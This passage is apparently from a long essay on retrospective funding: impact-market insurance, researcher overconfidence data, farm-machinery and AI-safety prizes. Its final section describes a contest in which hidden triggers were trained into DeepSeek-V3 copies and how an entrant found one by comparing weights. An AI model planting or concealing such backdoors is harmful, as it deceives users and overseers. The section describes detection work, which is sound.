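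*Compulsory insurance* could make the penalty fit the harm. The owner would have to buy a policy covering all the damage, which a trusted board would assess afterwards. Insurers would estimate the danger in advance, much as investors estimate the chance of success, and the board would need to act only if something went wrong. For the gamble with a 70% chance of causing $2 million in damage, a fair premium would be $1.4 million, and no owner would pay that to pursue a $400,000 reward.

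If *q* is the chance of harm and *H* is its size, a fair premium is *q* × *H*. A funder that pays the full value of success, *V*, then gives the owner a reason to go ahead only if

*p* × *V* − *q* × *H* ≥ *c*.

This is exactly the condition for the project to do more good than harm after its costs. In theory, then, insurance solves the problem completely, unlike the deposit. But the owner has to buy the policy before the work starts, because a project that has already turned out well is cheap to insure. Many researchers won't yet know that they will want to sell certificates.

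James Payor suggested that the insurers could sell put options on certificates. A *put option* lets its holder sell something at a fixed price, so it becomes more valuable as the market price falls. The insurers would have to own enough certificates in beneficial projects to offset the harm they had insured. This assumes that someone can accurately estimate the negative value of a harmful project, which no trial has attempted.

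People have also considered using insurance to control dangerous laboratory work. Cotton-Barratt argues that without liability for accidents, society in effect subsidises unsafe research relative to safe research. Liability alone may not be enough, because a laboratory may be unable to pay for the damage it causes. The law requires drivers to have insurance for the same reason.

### Why short selling does not help

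In ordinary markets, people who think a share is overpriced can *short* it. They borrow the share, sell it, and hope to buy it back for less before they have to return it. People who know a project is dangerous might seem able to drive down the price of its certificates in the same way.

But the certificates in the example are not overpriced. They have a 30% chance of being worth $400,000 and are otherwise worthless, so their average value is $120,000. A critic who borrows and sells them at that price only breaks even on average. If the critic pushes the price lower, other investors can profit by buying. The discussion includes a similar example of a project with a 10% chance of being worth $1 million. Its certificates are worth $100,000 on average, and anyone who shorts them below that price should expect to lose money.

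Short sellers profit by correctly predicting that certificates will sell for less, and they make no more money from a disaster than from a harmless failure. They could still be useful if they investigated a project and published evidence that persuaded funders not to pay. The price would then fall because the funders had changed their minds, so this relies on careful funders, just as attributed impact does. Drescher's team wanted to reward such exposés directly.

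### Keeping out dangerous work and careless funders

Organisers can also refuse to list dangerous projects. An ACX Grants announcement quoted in the wiki entry *impact market* says the organisers would screen projects and remove any that risked severe harm. It describes AI safety and efforts to expand the effective altruism movement as especially dangerous in this respect. The organisers would also encourage retrospective funders not to pay for work they thought could have caused harm.

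This takes little effort and probably prevents the most obvious disasters. Most people can see without a detailed forecast that running a car on wood gas is safer than altering a virus. Writing is harder to judge, because some readers may use as instructions what others take as a warning. One of Drescher's colleagues thought that the riskiest entry in their own contest might be an essay on the future of nuclear war, because it could give ideas to people who wanted to do harm. The colleague said it could also be the most valuable entry.

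Excluding whole fields avoids such decisions, but it would rule out AI safety, where payment afterwards has some of its clearest advantages. Some defenders would accept this loss. One commenter argued that better funding for education, mental health and cooperation would make humanity better able to handle existential risks, even if the market never directly funded work on those risks.

Vetting the funders has a similar advantage, but its limit is clearer because it requires someone to control the market. The organisers of a central website can decide who may buy, and Drescher stressed that the team could hide certificates or shut its site down at any time. Nobody would have these powers over a decentralised market run on a blockchain, one of the designs that most worry Givoli and Cotton-Barratt. They also warn that if people can earn money by recruiting new funders, some will recruit careless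 ones.

Organisers who can sell certificates in the market itself also stand to gain a great deal if it succeeds and lose little if it does harm. Givoli and Cotton-Barratt therefore want funders to pay for work on impact markets only in advance. Closing a market would also wipe out the investments of people who had used it in good faith, so organisers might hesitate to close one even when they should.

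### Whether companies, prizes and grants are any better

Defenders of impact markets reply that ordinary companies have the same asymmetry. *Limited liability* means that shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but not their homes, even if the company poisons a river. The usual justification is that people would otherwise invest too little in new ventures. Cautious researchers need similar protection, since few would start any project if they could lose everything they owned because of one accident.

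This answer is good for most research, because courts and regulators can punish the organisation that did the harm, and the same laws apply whether it hoped for profits or a retrospective payment. It is a poor answer for harms that nobody can trace or reverse, which are also a worry when companies cause them. Impact markets could also pay for dangerous things that no company can sell, such as the blog post on AI.

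Drescher also observes that long-running prize contests don't routinely cause catastrophes. This is somewhat reassuring about prizes with familiar goals. But the Ansari XPRIZE's safety record is little evidence that rewards for virology would be safe, because an accident in that contest could have killed a pilot but not started a pandemic.

Grants have this problem too, as the critics admit, so the useful comparison is between the projects that each method would fund. In the discussion's example, foundations set aside $10 million to buy certificates in five years instead of making grants. Some projects start in the hope of payment, and others lose the grants they would have received. A funder would have judged each lost project good in advance, whereas the new ones need only a chance of looking good later. The new projects may include excellent ones that the foundations overlooked, but also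 ones that every funder saw and sensibly rejected. Nobody has measured the proportions, and the trials were too small and too carefully screened to reveal them.

The most convincing defence is that careful funders can refuse to pay for projects that risked harm but happened to turn out well. This works if there are only a few possible buyers, investors know who they are, and everyone believes those buyers will refuse. The small trials of 2023 and 2024 roughly met these conditions, so the objection was no reason to stop them. The objection is stronger against a large, open market in which anybody can buy.

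### Harm that leaves nobody to collect from

Penalties work only if the owner, or an insurer, can pay them. Leaders of reinsurance companies, which insure other insurers, told Pielke they would cover experiments that give viruses new abilities, but not against losses large enough to threaten the insurers themselves (*How to Regulate Gain-of-Function Research*). Pielke cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost $16 trillion. The reinsurance industry had $638 billion of capital in 2022, about 4% of that estimate.

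Even unlimited capital would not make penalties effective against the risk of human extinction. Suppose a project has a 99% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 1% chance of killing everyone. A deposit adds nothing to what the owner stands to lose, because the owner would die too and have no use for the money. No court would be left to hear a claim, so an insurer would never have to pay for the extinction and has no financial reason to charge for the risk.

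Refusing to reward success doesn't have this defect, since the funder refuses after things have gone well. But 99 times in 100 the funder would see a useful result and a healthy population, and would have to turn the owner down because of a danger that had left no trace. Every other funder would have to refuse too. *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016) argues that for viruses that could cause a pandemic, even a very low chance of an accident may be unacceptable. Somebody therefore has to assess the danger and be able to forbid the work before it starts, even if the payment for success comes later.

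## Do researchers predict their own success better than funders do?

The argument for making researchers bear the loss depends on their knowing their own chances better than a funder does. Forecasters would split this into two skills. *Discrimination* is telling strong projects from weak ones. *Calibration* is giving accurate odds, so that about 40% of the projects given a 40% chance succeed. A doctor who predicts recovery rates of 90% and 60% for two groups of patients, when the true rates are 50% and 10%, discriminates well but is badly calibrated.

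Screening needs both skills, because researchers enter for a prize only if they believe their chance is at least *c*/*P*. Suppose A and B, whose true chances are 50% and 10%, can't tell whose project is better. Each estimates a 30% chance, which is right on average. A $250,000 prize requires a chance of at least 40%, so neither enters. Attracting either of them takes a prize of about $333,000, which attracts both and exceeds the $300,000 that a success is worth.

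Now suppose they know whose project is better but are both too hopeful, so that A estimates an 80% chance of success and B estimates 40%. Both enter for a $250,000 prize. A funder that knew about their optimism could cut the prize to $150,000, which attracts only people who believe their chance is at least two thirds. A would still enter, but would lose $25,000 on average and might not enter again. Cutting the prize also works only if everyone is similarly optimistic. If A is realistic and B estimates 60%, a smaller prize drives A away before B.

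### Authors who ranked their own papers

The best evidence on how well researchers can tell their stronger work from their weaker work comes from machine-learning conferences, where researchers often submit several papers at once. *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) asked authors to rank their own submissions by quality in January 2023, just after the deadline for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Of the 4,505 authors with more than one paper, 1,342 did so, covering 2,592 of the conference's 6,538 submissions. They knew their answers would not affect which papers were accepted.

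Su and colleagues combined these rankings with the reviewers' scores using a method called the *Isotonic Mechanism*, which changes the scores as little as possible to make them agree with the author's ranking. For example, if four papers score 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author thinks the third is better than the second, the 7 and the 4 both become 5.5. To test the method, they adjusted one reviewer's score for each paper and compared it with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment reduced the average squared error by about 21%, from 2.57 to 2.02.

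Some of that improvement may have come from the averaging. When reviewers' scores are noisy and an author's papers are of similar quality, replacing a 7 and a 4 with two 5.5s tends to reduce the error even if the author ranked the papers at random. But the rankings did contain information. On a scale of 1 to 10, authors' top-ranked papers averaged 4.80 and their bottom-ranked papers averaged 4.50. The difference is small, and for 42% of authors the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as well as the top-ranked one.

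The rankings did better at predicting citations. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, followed 1,527 of the papers for 16 months. They compared each author's highest- and lowest-ranked papers, then did the same with the reviewers' final scores:

| Papers compared | Average citations, higher-placed paper | Average citations, lower-placed paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, by the author's ranking | 27.4 | 13.8 |
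| Accepted, by reviewers' scores | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected, by the author's ranking | 12.4 | 6.4 |
| Rejected, by reviewers' scores | 10.0 | 9.2 |

A few very popular papers account for much of the gap. Among accepted papers, the median was 8 citations for authors' favourites and 6 for their least favourites. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were the favourite of at least one author, and 14 were their author's highest-scored paper in review. That difference is small, and chance would account for many of the 17, because an author with two papers has to rank one of them first. Authors may also have worked harder to promote their favourites. Su and colleagues still found the gap after excluding self-citations, but talks and other publicity over the 16 months could have contributed to it.

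Authors therefore seem to know something about their papers that reviewers miss, but this doesn't show that a prize would separate A from B. Each author compared only their own papers, whereas A and B may never have seen each other's projects. The authors were also ranking finished papers, while someone deciding whether to enter for a prize has no results yet.

Even people who know the work equally well often disagree about its quality. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey at NeurIPS 2021, another large machine-learning conference. Co-authors of the same two papers disagreed about which was better 32% of the time, and authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions about as often (34%).

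A funder could use researchers' knowledge of their own projects without asking them to risk any money. It could invite several proposals from each applicant and ask them to rank their proposals. ICML started doing something similar with papers in 2026. When authors and reviewers strongly disagree about a paper, the conference alerts the people overseeing the reviews without telling them which side thought better of it (Su and Su, *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*). The overseers can then look at the reviews again or find another reviewer.

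Authors may stop ranking papers honestly once the rankings have consequences. For example, they may favour the paper of a student who is about to look for a job. Su, Zhang and colleagues (*Rejoinder*, 2026) take this concern seriously, and reported in May 2026 that a randomised experiment was under way at that year's conference. Prizes have an advantage because entrants act on what they believe and don't have to tell the funder anything.

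### How optimistic researchers are

Authors were fairly realistic when they compared their own papers. On average, those at ICML gave their bottom-ranked paper a 37% chance of scoring at least as well as their top-ranked one, and this happened 42% of the time. Authors are much worse at estimating a paper's chance of success.

Authors in the NeurIPS survey made 9,907 forecasts of the chance that the conference would accept a particular paper. Although the question included the acceptance rate of recent years, about 21%, their median forecast was 70%. The conference accepted 25.8%. Forecasts of up to 35% were quite accurate, so authors who doubted their papers were usually right to. Above 35%, the forecasts had no relation to the result, and authors who were almost certain of success did no better than those who thought the odds were even.

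If these authors had been deciding whether to enter for the $250,000 prize, the 40% cut-off would have excluded few of them, because more than 85% of their forecasts were at least that high. Only 27% of all the forecasts were for accepted papers, so at most 32% of the entrants could have succeeded, and the average entrant would have lost more than $20,000.

The forecasts were poor partly because the conference's decisions were inconsistent. NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23% of them. Nobody can predict such decisions well, but a realistic author would have allowed for this and given an estimate closer to 25%. Authors were also not paid for accuracy, and Rastogi and colleagues caution that some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers.

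Medical researchers at the start of a clinical trial are in a position more like that of a prize entrant. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the leaders of newly registered trials, and 740 replied, about one in six. They forecast whether the treatment would show a statistically significant benefit, whether the trial would recruit enough patients, and whether it would finish on time:

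| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Chance that a success had a higher forecast than a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit (104 trials) | 60% | 43% | 76% |
| Full recruitment (281 trials) | 79% | 43% | 64% |
| Finishing on time (536 trials) | 72% | 13% | 55% |

Random guessing would give 50% in the last column, so the researchers had some ability to tell which treatments would work. But their stated odds were so far off that, by the usual measure of accuracy, they did no better than someone who always answered 50%. In this case, a funder that knew how optimistic the entrants were might correct for it by offering a smaller prize.

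Their forecasts of finishing on time were much worse, and delays cost money because staff still need their salaries. If A's project costs $150,000 instead of the expected $100,000, A needs a 60% chance of success to break even on a $250,000 prize. Even if A had correctly estimated the chance at 50%, A would lose $25,000 on average.

### Inventors who were told to stop

People might be more careful when their own money is at stake than when they answer a survey. Independent inventors provide a test, since they usually pay for their own work. According to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*, only 7% of their inventions reach the market and 60% of those lose money, so fewer than 3% of all their inventions reach the market without losing money.

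Thomas Åstebro surveyed 780 Canadian inventors about what they did after getting expert advice. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* reports that after experts advised them to stop, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time on their inventions. The advice predicted well which inventions would fail. Optimists spent 166% more after receiving it than pessimists did, and inventors who had already spent more were also more likely to persist. General overconfidence in their own judgement made no difference. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, which also studied inventors who had consulted a Canadian agency, similarly found that the longer people had worked on an invention, the more likely they were to discount the advice.

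The 51% who kept spending time on their inventions may have enjoyed it as a hobby, so they are less worrying than the 29% who kept spending money. The inventors are also not typical scientists. But they show that having to pay for failure doesn't reliably make people realistic, and prizes depend on that effect. More encouragingly, about seven in ten spent no more money after the experts advised them to stop.

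### What reviewers' scores predict

Funders judge projects from the outside, usually by asking other scientists to score proposals. In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) tested such scores on more than 130,000 research grants from the US National Institutes of Health. According to Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the paper, *Does peer review choose the best science?*, grants whose scores were worse by one standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, led to 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. Slides on the study from COSSA (2015) report a similar difference in citations, 16%, among applicants with similar records, so reviewers were doing more than recognising successful scientists.

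Averages over so many grants can hide how poorly a score predicts the results of any one of them. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the agency seldom funds proposals below that level. Among these, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a 2025 review, reconciles the two analyses by suggesting that reviewers can recognise the top 2% and the clearly weak proposals but can't rank those in between. The agency has to choose among these middle proposals. In 2025 it funded 13% of the proposals it reviewed, according to Good Science Project's *America Already Built the World's Largest Science-Vetting Machine*.

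Both analyses make reviewers look worse than they are, because they include only projects that received money. A driving test would also seem to predict safety poorly if researchers compared only people who had passed. Conference data avoid this problem, because authors often publish rejected papers elsewhere. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) examines 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference rejected, and compares ways to choose which to add if the conference had had room for 10% more papers. The papers with the highest average scores received more citations than papers chosen by lottery would have. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked far more than the others did would have worked about as well as a lottery.

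Wang's result counts against the view that panels mostly suppress brilliant ideas that a single reviewer can recognise. But it doesn't rule out that authors know something the whole panel doesn't. It also concerns finished papers, which are easier to judge than proposals.

Reviewers often disagree about proposals. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders. The reliability of the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, where 0.75 counts as good and 1 would mean that only differences between applications affected them. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers caused only 3% of the disagreement, so replacing them would help little. Scores that depend heavily on who reviewed a proposal can't predict its results very well, though agreement wouldn't guarantee accuracy either, since reviewers can all be wrong together.

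Applicants can now also use AI to write more persuasive proposals. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* describes a study in which heavy use of AI raised a proposal's chance of funding from the National Institutes of Health by about four percentage points. The resulting projects produced about 5% more papers, but few that were highly cited. The study found no such pattern at the National Science Foundation, so it is too early to say that AI has made proposals harder to judge.

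None of these studies asked researchers and funders to forecast the same projects before the work began and then measured how much good the work did. The ICML experiment comes closest, but conference acceptance mostly reflects what reviewers like, and citations reflect what other researchers find useful or fashionable. Statistical significance is also a poor measure of value. A trial showing that a popular drug doesn't work counts as a failure in Benjamin and colleagues' survey, although it could spare thousands of patients a useless treatment.

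On present evidence, researchers probably know which of their ideas is best, but often don't know whether it is good enough to stake $100,000 on. Funders can benefit from what researchers do know by giving them grants and letting them choose their own projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Making researchers also bear the losses from failed projects is harder to justify if they don't know the odds of success.

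### What overconfidence costs, and who pays

If B believes the chance of success is 40% when it is actually 10%, a $250,000 prize is just enough to make B enter. As in the earlier example of an overconfident B, B then loses $75,000 on average while the funder gains $5,000. Their combined loss of $70,000 is the same as society's loss if the funder had given B a grant, so the prize protects the funder from B's bad forecast but doesn't prevent the waste.

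In a field with equal numbers of As and Bs, the result depends on how many of the Bs are this overconfident. The table gives average gains for each pair of researchers:

| Share of Bs who enter | A's gain | B's gain | Funder's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $0 | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Half | $25,000 | −$37,500 | $27,500 | $15,000 |
| 71% | $25,000 | about −$53,600 | about $28,600 | $0 |
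| All | $25,000 | −$75,000 | $30,000 | −$20,000 |

If every B enters, the prize leads to the same projects as giving everyone a grant and wastes the same $20,000, except that researchers bear the loss instead of the funder. The funder's accounts look better as more Bs enter, so a funder that judged the prize by its budget would think it was working best when it was doing the most damage.

Prizes can also select for overconfidence even when researchers are right on average. Suppose three researchers each have a 30% chance of success, but one believes it is 10%, one 30% and one 50%. Only the third enters for a $250,000 prize, and loses $25,000 on average. When projects are about equally promising, the entrants are those who overestimate their chances the most.

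Caution makes up for some of this. A researcher with $150,000 in savings and the cautious preferences described earlier would end up with $50,000 after a failure or $300,000 after a success. To enter, this researcher has to believe in a chance *p* for which

*p* × ln 6 ≥ ln 3,

or about 61%. A cautious B who believes 40% therefore stays out. But so does a cautious A who correctly believes 50%, and a little overconfidence would bring A back in. Optimism can thus rescue good projects that realistic people of modest means would refuse, though it does so by leading them to take a risk that they would turn down if they knew the odds.

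Åstebro's study of inventors suggests a cheaper remedy: giving entrants an independent assessment before they spend their money. Some would ignore a poor assessment, but many might decide not to enter. Somebody would have to pay the assessors, though, and the funder has little financial reason to do it because it gains $5,000 on average from every B who enters.

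## Does the promise of a prize bring forth good work? Technology prizes and AI safety contests

Overconfident researchers enter contests they are likely to lose, so a large number of entries doesn't show that a prize is working. A prize works only if it leads to good research that people would not have done anyway. Measuring this requires comparing fields that had a prize with similar fields that did not, and few people have tried. The most careful attempt is a study of English farm machinery.

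### Medals for farm machinery

From 1839, the Royal Agricultural Society of England gave prizes for new implements at its annual show. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, used a century of its records, covering 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The society published a list of prizes a year before each show. Its engineers then tested the machines, for example by using reapers to cut crops on a working farm, and the judges could withhold a prize if nothing was good enough. They could also reward inventions for which no prize had been listed. The society promised 205 silver medals in advance but awarded 498, so most were a small-scale form of retrospective funding.

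Brunt and colleagues sorted the inventions into twelve types of machinery. For each type, they checked whether entries and patents rose when the society offered more prizes, after allowing for long-term trends and for changes that affected every type at once.

| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | Less than 1% more |
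| One more medal of any kind | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12% to 16% more |

Between 1856 and 1872, the society awarded prizes on a three-year rotation set in advance. The first year covered tillage and drainage, the second growing and harvesting crops, and the third preparing crops for market and food for cattle. This makes it harder to attribute a rise in patents to the society choosing types of machinery that were already improving quickly. In these years, an extra medal was also associated with 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, which suggests the inventions had some value.

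This is decent evidence, but there isn't much of it. Brunt and colleagues found no clear effect on patents over the whole century or between 1853 and 1880. The 53% rise in entries and the 18% rise in renewed patents also become much less certain once they account for the cash the society offered alongside the medals.

The prizes might also have drawn inventors away from other machinery, but they had no clear effect on the chance that an inventor switched types. Of the 705 people who entered during the rotation years, 454 entered at least twice, and 95 of those switched. However, an inventor who knew that reapers would have their turn next year could have delayed a patent until then, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered. Brunt and colleagues suggest that these inventors learned from the list of prizes which improvements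 farmers needed. If so, the society could perhaps have achieved part of the effect by publishing a list of needed improvements without offering prizes.

The prize money was not enough to pay for the work. On average, a cash prize covered about a third of the price of one machine, and in 1848 manufacturers complained that even winners did not recover their expenses. Doubling the number of cash prizes raised entries by 23%, but making each prize larger did not raise them. Winners wanted the society's approval, which they could advertise to farmers, and so they recovered their costs from customers. A researcher who proves a theorem has no machines to sell, although a well-known prize may help them get their next job.

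The Royal Society of Arts at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. Khan's *Prestige and Profit* reports that those with commercially valuable inventions usually chose the patent. A large prize could also fail to produce the invention it was offered for. In 1852 the Royal Agricultural Society offered £1,000 for a fertiliser as good as imported Peruvian guano at about £5 a ton. According to Nesta nobody ever won, so the society paid nothing, but farmers still had to buy guano.

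### When entrants spend more than the prize

Teams competing for modern technology prizes have also spent far more than the prizes paid out. Brunt and colleagues report that 26 teams spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE. On average, a team spent about $4 million for a one in 26 chance of winning, which was worth less than $400,000. The teams must have either wanted something besides the prize money, such as publicity or future customers, or greatly overestimated their chances.

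The sponsor's $10 million brought in ten times as much from other people, which supporters of prizes call *leverage*. But that spending is a cost, and a high ratio can be a sign of waste. Suppose ten teams each spend $10 million, and the winning design is worth $80 million to the public. The sponsor pays only $10 million, but the teams have spent $100 million in total, which is more than the design is worth.

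This loss could become a gain if the losing teams leave behind useful designs and trained engineers. If these are worth $30 million, the contest produces $110 million of value for the $100 million spent. The loss could also become a gain if the money came from people who would otherwise have spent it on something less useful. A company that sponsors a spacecraft instead of a racing yacht takes little away from research, but the loss is large if a laboratory abandons a promising project to enter a contest. Nobody can calculate these effects from the ratio alone, and the ratio is itself uncertain, with estimates for the Ansari prize ranging from ten to forty times the purse.

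DARPA's driverless vehicle races probably had lasting benefits. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle completed a 142-mile desert course fastest, but no vehicle finished and DARPA paid no prize. It doubled the prize for 2005, when five vehicles completed a 132-mile course and Stanford's team won. Leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams later worked on Google's driverless car project, which became Waymo. Sigurdson (2021) compared researchers who took part in the 2005 race with similar researchers who did not. Over the next ten years, participants worked with 31% more co-authors a year and were more likely to publish with people from other disciplines. This suggests that the race helped build a research community, though co-authorship does not measure the quality of the research.

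The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $30 million in all, mostly for landing a privately funded craft on the Moon and driving it across the surface. Nobody had won by the deadline in 2018, though teams had reportedly invested more than $420 million. Kay (2011), who interviewed and observed the teams, found that prestige and the chance to develop the technology attracted them more than the cash. Raising money sometimes distracted them from engineering. Kay concluded that prizes may need accompanying seed funding, and the organisers of the later Longitude Prizes came to the same view.

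The $1.5 billion commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine achieved more than any of these contests, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. But an effective vaccine was already on sale in rich countries, so donors were mainly paying companies to supply poorer countries with a kind of product they knew how to make. This is good evidence that companies respond to guaranteed sales, but much weaker evidence about whether researchers will take on a problem that may have no solution.

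### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

Even good winning work may owe nothing to the prize. Suppose a funder pays $250,000 for successes worth $300,000 each, but half of the winners would have done the same research on a university salary. The funder is paying $500,000 for each success that the prize adds. If *a* is the share of successes that would not have happened otherwise, the funder gains only when

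*a* × *V* > *P*.

With these figures, more than five in six winners must owe their success to the prize. Grants can be wasted in the same way on projects that another funder would have supported, but the risk is greater with a prize because entrants must already have another source of money.

The AI Alignment Prize ran into this problem. It rewarded published ideas on *AI alignment*, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who had earlier helped to run the Impact Purchase, paid for it. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, in *Announcement*, called the first round a success and tripled its prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 because the entries were so good. LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a page on the forum where many entrants published their work, gives figures for all four rounds:

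| Round | Entries | Prizes | Total paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January to March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

(The same page gives the total as $50,000, but the rounds add up to $60,000.) Fewer people entered even as the average payment per entry rose fivefold. Part of the fall may come from a change in counting, because Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) counted participants in the third round and allowed each person only one entry in the fourth, whereas earlier entrants could submit several pieces. Entrants also did not know how generous the judges would be. Still, if money had been the main attraction, more people should have noticed that their chances were improving.

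In the second round, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter won the $5,000 first prize for a paper on how learning systems can come to pursue the wrong goals. After Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) published the results in *Announcement*, a reader complained that the 67-page paper was already under way when the contest began. The reader saw no point in rewarding it if the aim was to prompt new work.

Christiano replied that he wanted a world in which people who do good alignment research have plenty of money. A rule against paying for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only in the sense that he would keep it instead of a researcher getting it. He also thought such a rule would work badly, because every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had made a difference, and the judges would find it hard to tell who was exaggerating.

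This is a good reason not to question winners about their motives. It also means the calculation above overstates how much a funder like Christiano loses, because money paid to a researcher who would have done the work anyway isn't lost if it pays for more research. But that is an argument for giving good researchers money, and a grant would give it to them sooner. A prize makes them do the work first and risk going unpaid, which is justified only if it improves what they do or who does it.

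When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019), in *Announcement*, published the final results and closed the prize, readers and entrants discussed whether it had caused the work. One winner said that without the prize, an essay setting out a research programme would probably have appeared much later or not at all, because the winner was normally reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. A student who had won in the third round developed the idea in spare time, for five to ten hours a week, but had also used it in an application to a research centre and as a project for a statistics course. Someone else had considered writing more to compete for the money, but did not.

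People who did not enter gave clearer reasons. One expected to need about a month to produce anything that could win, which is a lot of work for an average payment of $375, or even $2,000. Others felt that they could not compete with professional researchers. One reader looked through the winners and could not find any who worked full-time on something else, except those with financial support that left them free to enter. The student was a partial exception, but the prize seems mostly to have paid people who already had a way to do the research.

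One of the organisers said that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and thought that offering ten times as much might mostly attract bad entries. After hearing from entrants, the organiser concluded that it could be better to pay beginners smaller, steadier sums for study and mentoring, which is close to a system of small grants.

A defender of the prize replied that it had not lasted long enough. If a few people produce most of the best research, the early prizes will go to those already in the field. Others will work to catch up only when they see that the money keeps coming, which could take more than a year. On this view, a sponsor should promise in advance to keep paying. The prize had no such promise behind it and closed after little more than a year, so it could not test the idea.

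Some of the winning work proved influential. Scott Garrabrant won the first round for describing several ways in which a measure stops being useful once people or machines try to maximise it, and he and David Manheim later developed this into a paper. In the last round, he and Abram Demski won for *Embedded Agency*, a series on the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about. Garrabrant and Demski both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which paid people to study such problems. Everitt said that the recognition mattered more than the money, much as reaper manufacturers had found.

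### Larger contests and easier checking

In 2022 Christiano's research organisation, the Alignment Research Center, held a larger contest on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer themselves. Entrants proposed ways to train such a system, and the organisers looked for cases in which the training would fail. LessWrong reports 197 entries, 32 winners and $274,000 in prizes. The winners contributed partial ideas, not a full solution. The contest attracted about five times as many entries as any round of the Alignment Prize, but the prize money was much larger and the question much narrower, so it is hard to say which attracted the extra entries.

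Other organisers tried to make the judging less dependent on opinion. The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 and 2023 offered $250,000 in prizes for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Anyone could check an entry by running the models. The judges gave eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes. The entrants had found real failures, but when Google researchers tried the eleven tasks on a larger model, performance improved again on six.

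SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety, paid $250,000 to eight teams for *benchmarks*, standard tests of how safe AI systems are. Researchers already have good reasons to publish benchmarks, because others use and cite them, so it is unclear how many more the prize produced. The Alignment Awards instead invited ideas on two theoretical problems: the risk that a system will pursue the wrong goal in situations unlike its training, and how to build a system that does not resist being switched off. Such ideas are harder to score, and the organisers had to rely on expert judges.

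Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reports that people were more willing to enter the Center for AI Safety's earlier contests when the topic belonged to mainstream research. It suggests waiting for a well-cited paper to define a problem before offering a very large prize for solving it. That seems sensible, but somebody has to pay for defining the problem first.

A prize for making AI more capable shows how many people a clear target can attract. ARC Prize (2024) offered $1 million for AI systems that could solve visual puzzles and received 17,789 entries from 1,430 teams. The best score in the contest rose from 33% to 55.5%, though nobody won the grand prize. At least seven well-funded start-ups changed their priorities to work on the puzzles. The contest clearly changed what people did, partly by drawing them away from other projects. A safety prize that drew researchers away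 from more important safety work could do harm even if it looked very successful.

### Finding a hidden trigger

In early 2026 Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for solving a problem with a definite answer. The organisers had trained hidden triggers into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from China, and into a smaller model for practice. Each model behaved normally until someone typed the right kind of input, which entrants had to find. People who work on AI safety care about this because someone could hide harmful behaviour in a model in the same way.

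tushard, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, gives the results that Jane Street published. About 15 people found the trigger in the practice model, and three fully solved the first large model. Its trigger was a starting position for the Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid, drawn in dots and the letter O. The model would then work out the next position. Nobody fully solved the other two.

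One successful attempt shows how cost limited the methods entrants could use. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an astrophysicist describes spending most of a month studying the large models' internal signals and getting nowhere. The method that had worked on the practice model was too expensive to run on models nearly a hundred times larger. On the last day, the entrant compared the altered models' weights, the numbers that determine their behaviour, with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Google's Gemini then found a pattern among the pieces of text that stood out, which led the entrant to the Game of Life. The entrant described this as sticking to basic methods rather than finding new ones.

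The organisers also had to spend money before anyone could enter. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, they apparently used 20,000 hours of processing time to prepare the large models. At $2 an hour, that would cost $40,000, nearly as much as the prize money. They also gave entrants free access to the models, a form of advance funding that let people without a large computer take part.

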